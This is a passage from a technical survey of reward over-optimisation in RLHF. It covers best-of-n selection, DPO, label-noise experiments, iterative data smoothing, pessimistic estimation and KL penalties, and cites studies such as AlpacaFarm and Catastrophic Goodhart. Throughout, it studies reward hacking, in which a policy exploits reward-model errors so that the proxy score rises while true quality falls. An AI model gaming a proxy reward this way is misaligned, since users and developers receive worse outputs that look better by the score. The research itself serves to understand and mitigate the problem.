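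Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, created such a fault on purpose. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n grew, best-of-n first improved the true reward and then reduced it, even when the fault affected only the top 5 per cent of answers. The chance that the best of n answers falls in that top 5 per cent is 40 per cent for n = 10 and 92 per cent for n = 50. From about n = 50, choosing among the samples at random, but favouring high scores, gave roughly 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the top answer.

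Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point. The theorem is too general as stated, but it holds if average true reward, plotted against proxy rank, itself has at most one turning point.

Optimisation can reduce true quality even when errors do not favour bad answers on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found that the errors of the reward models it examined did not have heavy tails, and proved that light-tailed errors independent of quality do not lead to over-optimisation. It therefore attributed the decline that Gao and colleagues observed to a dependence between error and quality. In one of its examples, true quality has a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with variance 4, and all other answers get the correct score. The error averages zero at every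 level of quality, yet answers with a proxy reward of at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those with a proxy reward of at least 3 average only 0.34. Most of the top scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers are rarer.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 TL;DR comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven values of the KL coefficient λ for each method. As a stand-in for gold reward,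 they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. The reinforcement-learning law, d(α − β log d), fit the results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. The best-of-n law, which is quadratic in d, fit about equally well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve in √KL but don't show which of the two laws is better.

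Many of the runs that moved far from the reference model did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost at once. The largest model over-optimised less, and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. The researchers also tried correcting for length, since DPO tends to produce ever longer answers. This changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not prevent the decline. Developers could not easily have spotted the problem from the training statistics, because for DPO and SLiC the implicit reward's accuracy on the preference pairs had little or no correlation with the quality of the model's summaries.

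DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset, so it is less obvious how unfamiliar answers can do harm. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the loss depends on the relative probabilities of the answers in each pair and leaves the probability of all other answers largely unconstrained. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other the reverse. The loss is at its minimum when the policy gives y₁ and y₂ half the probability each, but it is equally low when both have almost none and nearly all the probability goes to y₃, which nobody has judged. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

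This experiment used human labels, which contain errors, so it does not show how DPO would behave with error-free labels. The judge was also a language model with its own biases.

### Later experiments with gold reward models

The effect of the amount of data was the least regular part of the 2022 results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* re-examined this effect in 2026 with newer open models, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With error-free labels, this peak rose steadily but more and more slowly as the number of comparisons increased, and a simple law fitted it closely. The same pattern held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement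 learning under a KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues had also used their law to predict the effect of collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is k times the gain from a distance of d/k:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Each new reward model is trained on the policy's current answers, so the policy does not move as far from the reward model's training data. The predicted benefit, βd log k, offsets part of the loss from over-optimisation but does not change the α term.

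Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. Retraining the reward model made later rounds much more stable, but the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

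The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the original reference. In the formula's staged process, by contrast, each round continues from the last policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, it did not recover from its early over-optimisation, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a point between the last policy and that policy's starting point worked better, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely still did not recover.

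## What happens when label noise is added on purpose

Over-optimisation occurs even when every preference label is correct. To measure how much label noise worsens it, researchers reverse a share of the labels and compare the results. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlpacaFarm* while building a simulator that uses commercial language models instead of crowdworkers to compare answers, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They wanted the simulator to reproduce the failures of human feedback as well as its benefits.

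### Human, noisy and consistent labels

The experiments started from LLaMA 7B, an open language model, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the researchers collected three sets of labels for these pairs. Crowdworkers supplied the first set. For the second, the researchers created 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. They then replaced half of these labels with coin tosses. A coin toss matches the original label half the time, so this flipped 25 per cent of all the labels in the set. The third set came from GPT-4 alone, with a single prompt and no random sampling.

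They trained a reward model on each set and optimised against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on answers selected by best-of-n. They measured performance as the share of 805 instructions on which a judge preferred the policy's answer to Davinci003's. The judges came from the same source as the labels: crowdworkers for the first set, the 13 simulated annotators without the flips for the second, and GPT-4 for the third.

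With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose with the proxy reward and then fell. PPO did best after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run. With GPT-4 labels, no over-optimisation appeared. A developer who relied on the GPT-4 labels would conclude that much more optimisation was safe. Those labels also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, whereas PPO did better with human labels.

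Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels had made the reward models worse. They measured inconsistency by how often a further label differed from the majority of three. The rate was 35 per cent for the crowdworkers and 10 per cent for GPT-4. For the simulated annotators, it was 26 per cent before the label flips and 43 per cent after, so the simulated labels with added noise were less consistent than the human ones.

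### Noise or shared taste

In the third experiment, GPT-4 both supplied the preference labels and judged the resulting policies. A policy that learned to match GPT-4's preferences would therefore keep scoring well even if other judges thought its answers were getting worse. But this overlap cannot by itself explain the difference between the curves, because the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators also judged policies trained on their own labels, and those policies did over-optimise.

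To test the two explanations more directly, Dubois and colleagues added flips to GPT-4's labels, removed them from those of the 13 annotators, and ran best-of-n again. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n for both kinds of labeller. Over-optimisation was strongest with 13 annotators and flips, but it also seemed to occur with GPT-4 alone when some of its labels were flipped. GPT-4's underlying preferences were the same with and without the flips, so this is good evidence that noise caused the decline in win rate.

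The simulation is weaker evidence about human labels, because the researchers chose the noise level that made it resemble the result with human labels. They tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent, and chose 25 per cent because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. The result with human labels might have other causes, such as errors that the crowdworkers shared.

Shared taste did affect how large the improvements looked. PPO with noisy simulated labels raised the win rate from 37 to 47 per cent according to the simulated judges. Human judges gave the resulting policy 43 per cent, no better than the 44 per cent they gave the policy before PPO. They gave 50 per cent to a policy trained on GPT-4's labels and 55 per cent to one trained on human labels. With 805 instructions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so GPT-4's consistent labels probably did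 help, even when the judges were people. However, people judged the GPT-4-trained policy only at step 30, so we do not know whether they would have liked it less after more training.

A preference shared by all the judges could also hide over-optimisation in every experiment. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62 per cent of the time and the simulated annotators 64 per cent. After 40 steps of PPO on human labels, the average answer grew from 278 to 683 characters. If some of that extra length was padding, none of the win rates would show it.

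The GPT-4 result seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2022 experiments, where over-optimisation occurred with error-free labels. However, the AlpacaFarm researchers may have stopped before quality peaked. Best-of-1,024 is only about 5.9 nats from the reference policy, and quality peaks later with a larger reward model. AlpacaFarm's had 7 billion parameters, more than any of OpenAI's proxies. If the researchers did stop too soon, the flipped labels made quality peak earlier.

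### Accuracy holds up while confidence shrinks

Other results suggest that label noise hardly matters. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and used the data to train reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels were flipped. At 30 per cent, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

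Those percentages make the reward models look more robust than they are, because guessing gets half the pairs right. Suppose a reward model's best accuracy is 70 per cent. If it keeps 90 per cent of that, its accuracy is 63 per cent, and its lead over guessing has fallen from 20 points to 13. If it keeps 79 per cent, its accuracy is about 55 per cent, and its lead is about 5 points. The lowest figure came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. The chat version of the same model kept 93 per cent, but its developers had already used part of HH-RLHF to train it.

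Even so, most of the reward models still ranked answers fairly well with almost a third of their labels reversed. A short calculation shows why this is possible. Let P be the probability that the original labels prefer y₁ to y₂. If we flip each label with probability ε, the new labels prefer y₁ with probability

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P).

The first term counts correct copies of labels that favoured y₁, and the second counts flipped copies of labels that favoured y₂. Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

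P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½).

Flipping a random fraction ε of the labels shrinks every preference probability's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66. As long as ε is below one half, no probability crosses 0.5, so with enough labels the preferred answer in each pair stays the same.

The learned reward gap is log(P′ / (1 − P′)), and it shrinks unevenly. The table shows the gap that best fits the flipped labels on a single pair.

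| Gap without flips | 10% flipped | 25% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Infinite | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

When a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, small reward gaps shrink to roughly 1 − 2ε times their original size, and large gaps cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). With a quarter of the labels flipped, an answer that is 5 points worse than its rival looks only about twice as bad as one that is 1 point worse. A reward model cannot fit these shrunken gaps exactly. If A beats B and B beats C by 5 points each, the gap implied by the noisy labels is about 1.1 for all three pairs, but in any set of scores the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The scores the model learns therefore depend on which pairs are in the data.

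As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' probabilities concentrated around 0.5, which is the predicted shrinkage. This happened fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, a set of votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may contain more noise to begin with, which fits the formula. If a dataset already has a flip rate of ε₀, the combined shrinkage factor is (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2ε), so its probabilities start closer to 0.5. LMSYS was also one of the two datasets on which accuracy fell least, so confidence can fall sharply while accuracy barely changes.

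Flipping 30 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback even improved a standard measure, reducing the calibration error (the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.183 to 0.086. But a reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a still lower error, because it would predict 0.5 for every pair, and the first answer is better half the time if the two appear in random order.

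### How much trained policies lose

*Impact of Preference Noise* reports the effect of label noise on the policy itself, whereas Shen and colleagues did not train policies with their reward models. Gao, Alon and Metzler used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the source of correct labels and a 770-million-parameter T5 model as the policy. The policy generated eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They trained the policy on these pairs with DPO at λ = 0.5, for summaries (TL;DR) and for helpful dialogue (part of HH-RLHF), and repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

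The researchers added errors to the labels in three ways. Random noise flipped each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model with a larger or smaller noise scale, so most errors fell on pairs with similar gold rewards. Gaussian noise added a random error to each answer's gold reward before the two were compared, to imitate an imperfect AI judge. The researchers adjusted each method to give the same error rates, from 5 to 50 per cent, and measured how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to one from the starting policy.

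The win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply as noise increased. Another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30 per cent, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40 per cent. Training still helped at 45 per cent noise, with a win rate above one half, but did harm when the labels were completely random.

Shrinkage alone would produce a curve of this general shape. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and every label is correct except for the flips. The optimal DPO policy then favours the better answer by odds of

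((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/λ).

At λ = 0.5, the policy chooses the better answer 99 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of labels are flipped, 94 per cent when 20 per cent are, 84 per cent at 30, 69 per cent at 40, and 50 per cent at 50. Each further 10 points of noise lowers this share by more than the last. The share is not a win rate, but the calculation shows that a win rate can fall without over-optimisation. The noisy labels may have made the policy learn less. That would also explain why a stronger KL penalty failed to help, and sometimes hurt, since it too keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

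The calculation assumes unlimited labels. With a limited number, noise also makes it harder to tell which answer is better. When two answers are nearly equal, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the better answer's lead over 50 per cent by 1 − 2ε but barely changes the random variation in the count. Matching the original precision therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 4 times as many at 25 per cent flips, about 6 at 30, 25 at 40 and 100 at 45. A large dataset can absorb the first few of these factors with little loss of accuracy, but hardly a factor of 100.

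At equal error rates, the three kinds of noise did not differ significantly in the harm they caused. This is surprising, because confusing two nearly equal answers should do less harm than preferring a terrible answer to a good one. The use of win rate as the measure may partly explain the result, since it counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one the same.

The effect of filtering depended on the kind of noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler converted the gold model's reward gap for each pair into a Bradley–Terry probability and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, removed more than half the pairs. The policies still improved significantly at all noise rates when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian, because most errors were in the close pairs that the filter removed. Filtering did not help with random flips, because they were as common in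 pairs with large gaps as in close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made performance worse.

In practice, developers don't have a gold model to filter with. They would have to use a learned reward model instead, and its confidence scores would themselves come from noisy labels.

These experiments used small models, but *CompassDPO* (2026) found an effect in the same direction on a dataset of safety preferences. All the training methods it compared did worse as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 30 per cent, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to this noise.

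### How a reward model can rank well and still mislead

A reward model that ranks answers well can thus produce a policy that over-optimises or learns little. The main danger is that label flips shrink the reward gaps but some errors do not shrink along with the rest of the reward. If flips instead halved every reward gap, best-of-n would select the same answers, because it uses only their order. In reinforcement learning, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient λ.

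In the earlier example of rare overrated answers, the reward model was right except about one answer in 1,000, whose true quality was −3. Suppose that these overrated answers now get a proxy reward of 3, and that flipped labels halve the scores of ordinary answers but leave the overrated ones at 3, because hardly any labels involve them. The reward models trained with and without flips would perform almost equally on a held-out test. Their results would also be close under best-of-100, where the expected true quality is 2.1 without flips and 2.0 with them. Under best-of-1,000, it is 2.3 without flips and −0.7 with them. Without flips, the 1,000 answers usually include an ordinary one that scores above 3, but almost no ordinary answer scores that high once the scores are halved.

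*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example with five possible outputs, in which the proxy overrates two rare, poor ones. As the KL penalty weakens, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40 at λ = 0.05. With increasingly strong selection for the highest proxy score, true reward eventually falls towards 0.10.

Rescaling the rewards does not remove the problem. A developer who notices that scores are bunched together can restore the gaps between ordinary answers by doubling the scores or halving λ, but this also doubles the score of the unusual answer.

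### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Bunched scores also slow reinforcement learning, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Consider a policy that gives one answer probability p and another 1 − p, with a reward gap g between them. If p = σ(θ), where θ is the parameter that training adjusts, the expected reward rises with θ at the rate

p(1 − p) · g.

Halving the gap halves this slope, so learning takes twice as long. It also reduces the variance of the reward under this policy, p(1 − p) · g², to a quarter.

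Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a version of this for language models. The minimum time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance, so an eightfold drop in variance at least doubles it. This bound does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. Even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, training would take arbitrarily long if all the likely answers got almost the same score.

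To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models, treating another reward model as the ground truth. They made one proxy by compressing the true rewards without changing their order, so it was 100 per cent accurate but had a reward variance of 0.11. Another proxy, trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers, was right on only 66 per cent of such comparisons but had a variance of 0.63. The less accurate proxy improved the policy's true reward much faster. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could beat training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

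The advantage did not last with longer training on an inaccurate proxy, as true reward levelled off sooner and could decline. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy, though these correlations came from only a handful of reward models. In a second set of experiments, the reward model with the highest variance was also inaccurate, and it produced the largest gain in proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward.

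Held-out accuracy could also be misleading because it depended on which models wrote the test answers. A proxy trained only on other models' answers correctly ranked 76 per cent of answer pairs from those models, but only 59 per cent of pairs from the policy being trained. Such reward models were poor training signals and tended to cause over-optimisation.

Razin and colleagues did not flip any labels, so their result does not directly cover label noise. They also put all rewards on the same scale before training, which would undo a uniform shrinkage but not the ceiling on large gaps, and would enlarge any errors that had not shrunk. The theorem does not apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are.

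### Changing noise and optimisation together

Few experiments vary both the amount of noise and the strength of optimisation. AlpacaFarm provides a simple example, with best-of-n curves at four flip rates. Khalaf and colleagues also varied the amount of data. They trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, using either correct labels or labels with 25 per cent noise, the rate used in earlier work on reward model ensembles. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Over-optimisation appeared in runs with noisy labels, and the researchers could avoid it by stopping at the right n or by choosing less strictly among the samples. They needed some answers with known true rewards to find the right setting.

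*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports human evaluations in which ordinary PPO had improved the answers by step 79 but made them much worse by step 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. In a separate experiment with 15 per cent label noise, the paper's own method still reduced over-optimisation and outperformed the alternatives. That experiment used only one noise rate, so it gives little evidence of how far noise moves the peak in answer quality.

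The same law seems to describe how peak gold reward grows with the number of comparisons, whether labels are correct or noisy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found this over a wide range of dataset sizes, comparing correct labels with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. In the accompanying theory, noise lowers the guaranteed gain by a factor that depends on the noise scale relative to the spread of true quality, but it does not change how the gain grows with more data. The law does not predict how quickly answers deteriorate past the peak.

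## How one wrong label becomes a large reward error

Random label errors average out when many annotators judge the same pair. But in many preference datasets, most answers appear in only one comparison, so there are no other labels to offset a wrong one. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) studied how such labels affect training with the usual loss. They replaced the language model with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the policy chooses among a few fixed options, each with its own reward.

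The simplest example has three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, so option 1 wins each comparison with probability 0.73.

The thousand labels give a good estimate of the gap between options 1 and 2. Option 1 wins about 731 of them, so the best-fitting gap is log(0.731/0.269), or about 1. Options 1 and 3 have only one label, so the winner's share is 100 per cent and the best-fitting gap is infinite. If option 1 wins, the learned reward for option 3 is infinitely far below that for option 1, a large error but harmless to the policy. If option 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27, its learned reward is infinitely far above option 1's. A policy that maximises the learned reward then chooses option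 3 and gets a true reward of 0.

A larger dataset fixes this only if it contains more comparisons of the rare option. Zhu and colleagues considered datasets of n comparisons in which each comparison involves option 3 with probability 1/n. Option 3 then appears exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is about 0.37 for large n, and that comparison is labelled wrongly with probability 0.27. Both happen with probability about 0.10. They accordingly prove that the policy chooses a worthless option with probability at least 0.09, however large the dataset.

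Even a correct label can cause this failure. Suppose option 3 had a true reward of 0.5 and annotators compared it once, with option 2. If it correctly won, its learned reward would be infinitely far above option 2's, and therefore also above option 1's, because option 1 leads option 2 by a finite amount.

### Why maximisation finds the error

The risk grows quickly with the number of rare answers. Suppose annotators compare each of ten poor answers once with the same good answer, and each label has a 25 per cent chance of being flipped. The probability that all ten labels are correct is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, so there is about a 94 per cent chance that at least one poor answer has a false win and an unbounded reward.

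Although three-quarters of the labels are still correct on average, a maximising policy chooses the answer with the highest score, and here a false win produces that score. Even at a flip rate of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false win is 40 per cent with ten rare answers and over 99 per cent with a hundred.

The next table shows the 25 per cent case if annotators compare each poor answer with the good one more times. A poor answer that wins every comparison gets an unbounded reward, and one that wins most still scores higher than the good answer.

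| Comparisons per poor answer | Chance that at least one wins every comparison | Chance that at least one wins most comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 15% | 82% |
| 5 | 1% | 66% |
| 9 | under 0.01% | 39% |

A few extra labels remove nearly all the unbounded errors. The remaining errors are much smaller, but they can still easily lead the policy to choose a poor answer. For example, if a poor answer wins three comparisons out of five, the reward model scores it log(3/2), or about 0.4, above the other answer, whereas with unlimited labels it would score about 1.1 below.

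### Repeated passes over the same labels

In practice, training stops before any reward becomes infinite, so the size of the error depends partly on how many times the reward model passes over the data. When the learned gap is g, a single label widens it in proportion to σ(−g), the probability that the reward model still assigns to the opposite result. If each pass adds exactly σ(−g), a gap that starts at 0 exceeds 1 after three passes, 3 after 21, and 5 after about 150.

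The gap between options 1 and 2 settles near 1, because wins and losses pull it in opposite directions. It settles quickly because a thousand labels act on it. Further passes over the data therefore teach the reward model little more about this pair, but they keep widening the gap that depends on a single label.

Stopping early can prevent the failure. Zhu and colleagues proved that after one gradient step from equal rewards, each option's reward is proportional to its margin, meaning its wins minus its losses. If option 3 wins its only comparison, its margin is 1. Option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, so its margin is 461 and the policy correctly chooses it. But a single step also favours options that annotators compared often. An option that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons has a margin of 200, so it gets a higher reward than one that wins 90 of 100, which has a margin of 80.

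The researchers cite InstructGPT, whose reward model's loss on test data could rise after one pass, as an example of such overfitting in practice. In their own experiments on HH-RLHF, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and drew new labels from its scores with the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. With the ordinary loss, these models also began to overfit after one or two passes. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not raise the loss, but those labels contained no errors.

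Accuracy on test pairs fell less on TL;DR than on HH-RLHF. This kind of overfitting can fail to show up in accuracy because every wrong ranking counts equally. The logistic loss on a pair is about 0.74 if the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.1 points higher, and about 10 if the gap is 10 points.

### Smoothing the labels

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. For a comparison i between answers a and b, it works as follows:

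1. Set the label yᵢ to 1 if the annotator preferred a, and to 0 if the annotator preferred b.
2. Make one pass over the data, updating the reward model on the logistic loss. Each comparison counts as a win for a with weight yᵢ and as a win for b with weight 1 − yᵢ.
3. Move each label towards the reward model's current prediction, then return to step 2:

yᵢ ← (1 − β) · yᵢ + β · σ( r̂(a) − r̂(b) ).

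The number β, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the labels change. Suppose β = 0.7 and, after the first pass, the reward model gives a recorded winner a 60 per cent chance of being preferred. The label falls from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The best-fitting reward gap for this label alone is now log(0.72/0.28), or about 0.9, instead of infinity.

The method relies on learned rewards and labels changing at different speeds. In the bandit, the learned reward gap between two options changes at a rate proportional to how often annotators compared them, while every label changes at the rate β. With a suitable β, the gap for a frequently compared pair settles near its correct value before the labels have moved much, whereas the label for a rarely compared pair moves towards one half before the gap has grown. Unlike some corrections to the training loss, the method doesn't require knowing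 the flip rate.

The method needs to stop at the right time, because if training runs until nothing changes, all rewards provably become equal, even with unlimited data. Another version leaves the labels alone and gives uncertain comparisons less weight. Its training can end at the true rewards, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse and overfitted.

The researchers tested smoothing on bandits with 10 and 20 options and only 60 comparisons, using β = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01. With the ordinary loss, the reward model overfitted, and the policy over-optimised as it moved away from choosing uniformly at random. With smoothing, the test loss fell until it levelled off, and the policy reached the best possible reward. But they ran only one random seed, and they note that the outcome depends heavily on which labels are drawn.

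The language-model experiments used a 125-million-parameter policy trained with PPO against the reward models described above, with β set to 0.7 and the KL coefficient to 0.001. The gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary reward models but kept rising with smoothed ones. On TL;DR, the policies also differed significantly in gold reward, although the reward models had similar test loss and accuracy.

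Both methods used the version of the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so stopping reward training early did not prevent over-optimisation by itself. But smoothing also tends to shrink reward gaps, and at a fixed KL coefficient smaller gaps move the policy less. Part of smoothing's advantage may therefore be that the policy optimised more slowly. Because β is high, only 9 per cent of a label's value comes from the annotator after two updates, and from then on the reward model learns mostly from its own earlier predictions.

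### Pessimistic estimation

Another remedy keeps the ordinary reward estimate but gives less credit to answers with few comparisons. This is the idea of pessimism, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied to preference data. In the simplest case, annotators compare option k with a common reference option m times. Its pessimistic reward, relative to the reference, is

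r̂ₖ − c / √m,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose c = 6 and learned gaps cannot exceed 5. An option that wins its only comparison gets 5 − 6 = −1, which puts it below the reference. With 900 comparisons, the penalty would be only 0.2.

The learned gap must be limited, because subtracting 6 from an infinite gap still leaves an infinite gap. In the 2024 bandit experiments, the rewards had no limit, and the pessimistic method also overfitted and over-optimised. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the missing limit was the reason.

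The 2023 paper proves a guarantee for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features φ(x, y). With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's true reward falls short of the optimum by no more than

C · (κ/γ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The number γ reflects how informative the labels are, and it shrinks as the possible reward gaps grow. If gaps can reach 5, 1/γ is about 150. On a pair with such a large gap, the better answer almost always wins, so the labels carry little information about the gap's exact size.

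The coverage coefficient κ measures how well the comparisons cover the best answers:

κ = ‖ Σ^(−1/2) ( E[φ(x, y*)] − v ) ‖.

Here y* is the best answer to a prompt, v is the feature vector of a reference answer, and Σ is a matrix that records how often and how strongly the compared answers differed in each feature. If annotators compare the best answer only with the reference answer, and do so in a share s of all comparisons, κ is 1/√s. When s is 1 per cent, κ is 10, so matching the guarantee for full coverage takes 100 times as many comparisons.

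This coverage condition applies only to the best answers. Poor answers can be arbitrarily rare in the data, because rarer answers get a larger penalty. The ordinary estimate does not include this penalty, so a policy that maximises it needs good data on every answer that might get a high score by mistake. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which this policy loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average for any number of comparisons n > 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

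They simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each dataset size 100 times. With more comparisons, the ordinary reward estimate became more accurate on average over the kinds of pairs in the data, but the policy that maximised it did not improve. The loss of the pessimistic policy, which used the same estimate, fell towards zero.

If the best answer is rare in the data, the pessimism penalty may rule it out. The guarantee is then useful only for comparison with a policy whose answers the data cover well.

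Uncertainty is also hard to calculate for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty can serve as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy close to answers the data cover. Other researchers use disagreement among several reward models. Liu, Lu and Zhang (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization In RLHF*, proposed choosing the policy that does best against an adversarially chosen reward model, one that fits the labels well but gives low rewards. They argue that the ordinary loss for imitating demonstrations implicitly acts as such a safeguard.

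The three-option example shows why an adversary of this kind would target rare answers. Reducing option 3's infinite lead to zero raises the total logistic loss by only 0.69, because a single label supports that lead. Reducing option 1's lead over option 2 from 1 to zero raises the loss by about 111.

### When answers share features

As Liu and colleagues describe, the final layer of a real reward model computes every answer's score from a shared set of features (4,096 in LLaMA 7B) instead of learning a separate reward for each answer. If these features are fixed, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers in each comparison. If an answer has only common features, thousands of other labels help to determine its reward, so a single wrong label changes it very little.

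A wrong label is more dangerous when it involves a rare feature. Suppose only one comparison in the dataset includes an answer written in verse, and the annotator wrongly prefers it. Increasing the weight on verse always lowers the loss on that label, and no other label counteracts this. The model then gives a higher reward to every answer in verse, even for quite different prompts. Sharing features can therefore spread some errors, although it dilutes others. Zhu and colleagues describe their bandit as a simplified version of a reward model with about as many features as comparisons, where the data cover some features much better than others.

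The theory is incomplete for networks whose features change during training. The 2023 paper extends its error bound to nonlinear reward functions, but the bound includes a term that does not shrink as the number of labels grows. The paper leaves open how to remove this term.

The language-model experiments are consistent with the bandit mechanism but do not isolate it, because the researchers did not trace the fall in gold reward to particular labels and smoothing changes all the labels at once. The preprint of *Iterative Data Smoothing* calls the loss's failure on unbalanced data the "root cause" of overfitting and over-optimisation, while the published abstract claims only to analyse "potential reasons". The researchers also acknowledge that biased labels might contribute. Rare wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's experiments produced over-optimisation with error-free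 labels.

New comparisons can correct a false win if they involve the right answers. The 2023 analysis suggests asking annotators about pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover worst. Iterated RLHF does something similar by collecting labels on the current policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues found that it reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. If a false win led the policy to favour option 3, annotators would see that option much more often. As long as the policy still sometimes produced option 1, they could compare the two again, and option 3 would lose about 73 per cent of the time.

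## When a KL penalty does not protect against reward errors

Zhu and colleagues suggested a KL penalty as a rough substitute for pessimism. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that this protection can fail completely if the reward model makes extreme errors often enough. A policy can then reach any proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy, and its answers may be no better.

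### Heavy and light tails

As in the earlier derivation, write the proxy reward of an answer from the reference policy as P = X + Z, where X is true quality and Z is the reward error. The error has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve:

e^(st) · Pr(Z > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every s > 0.

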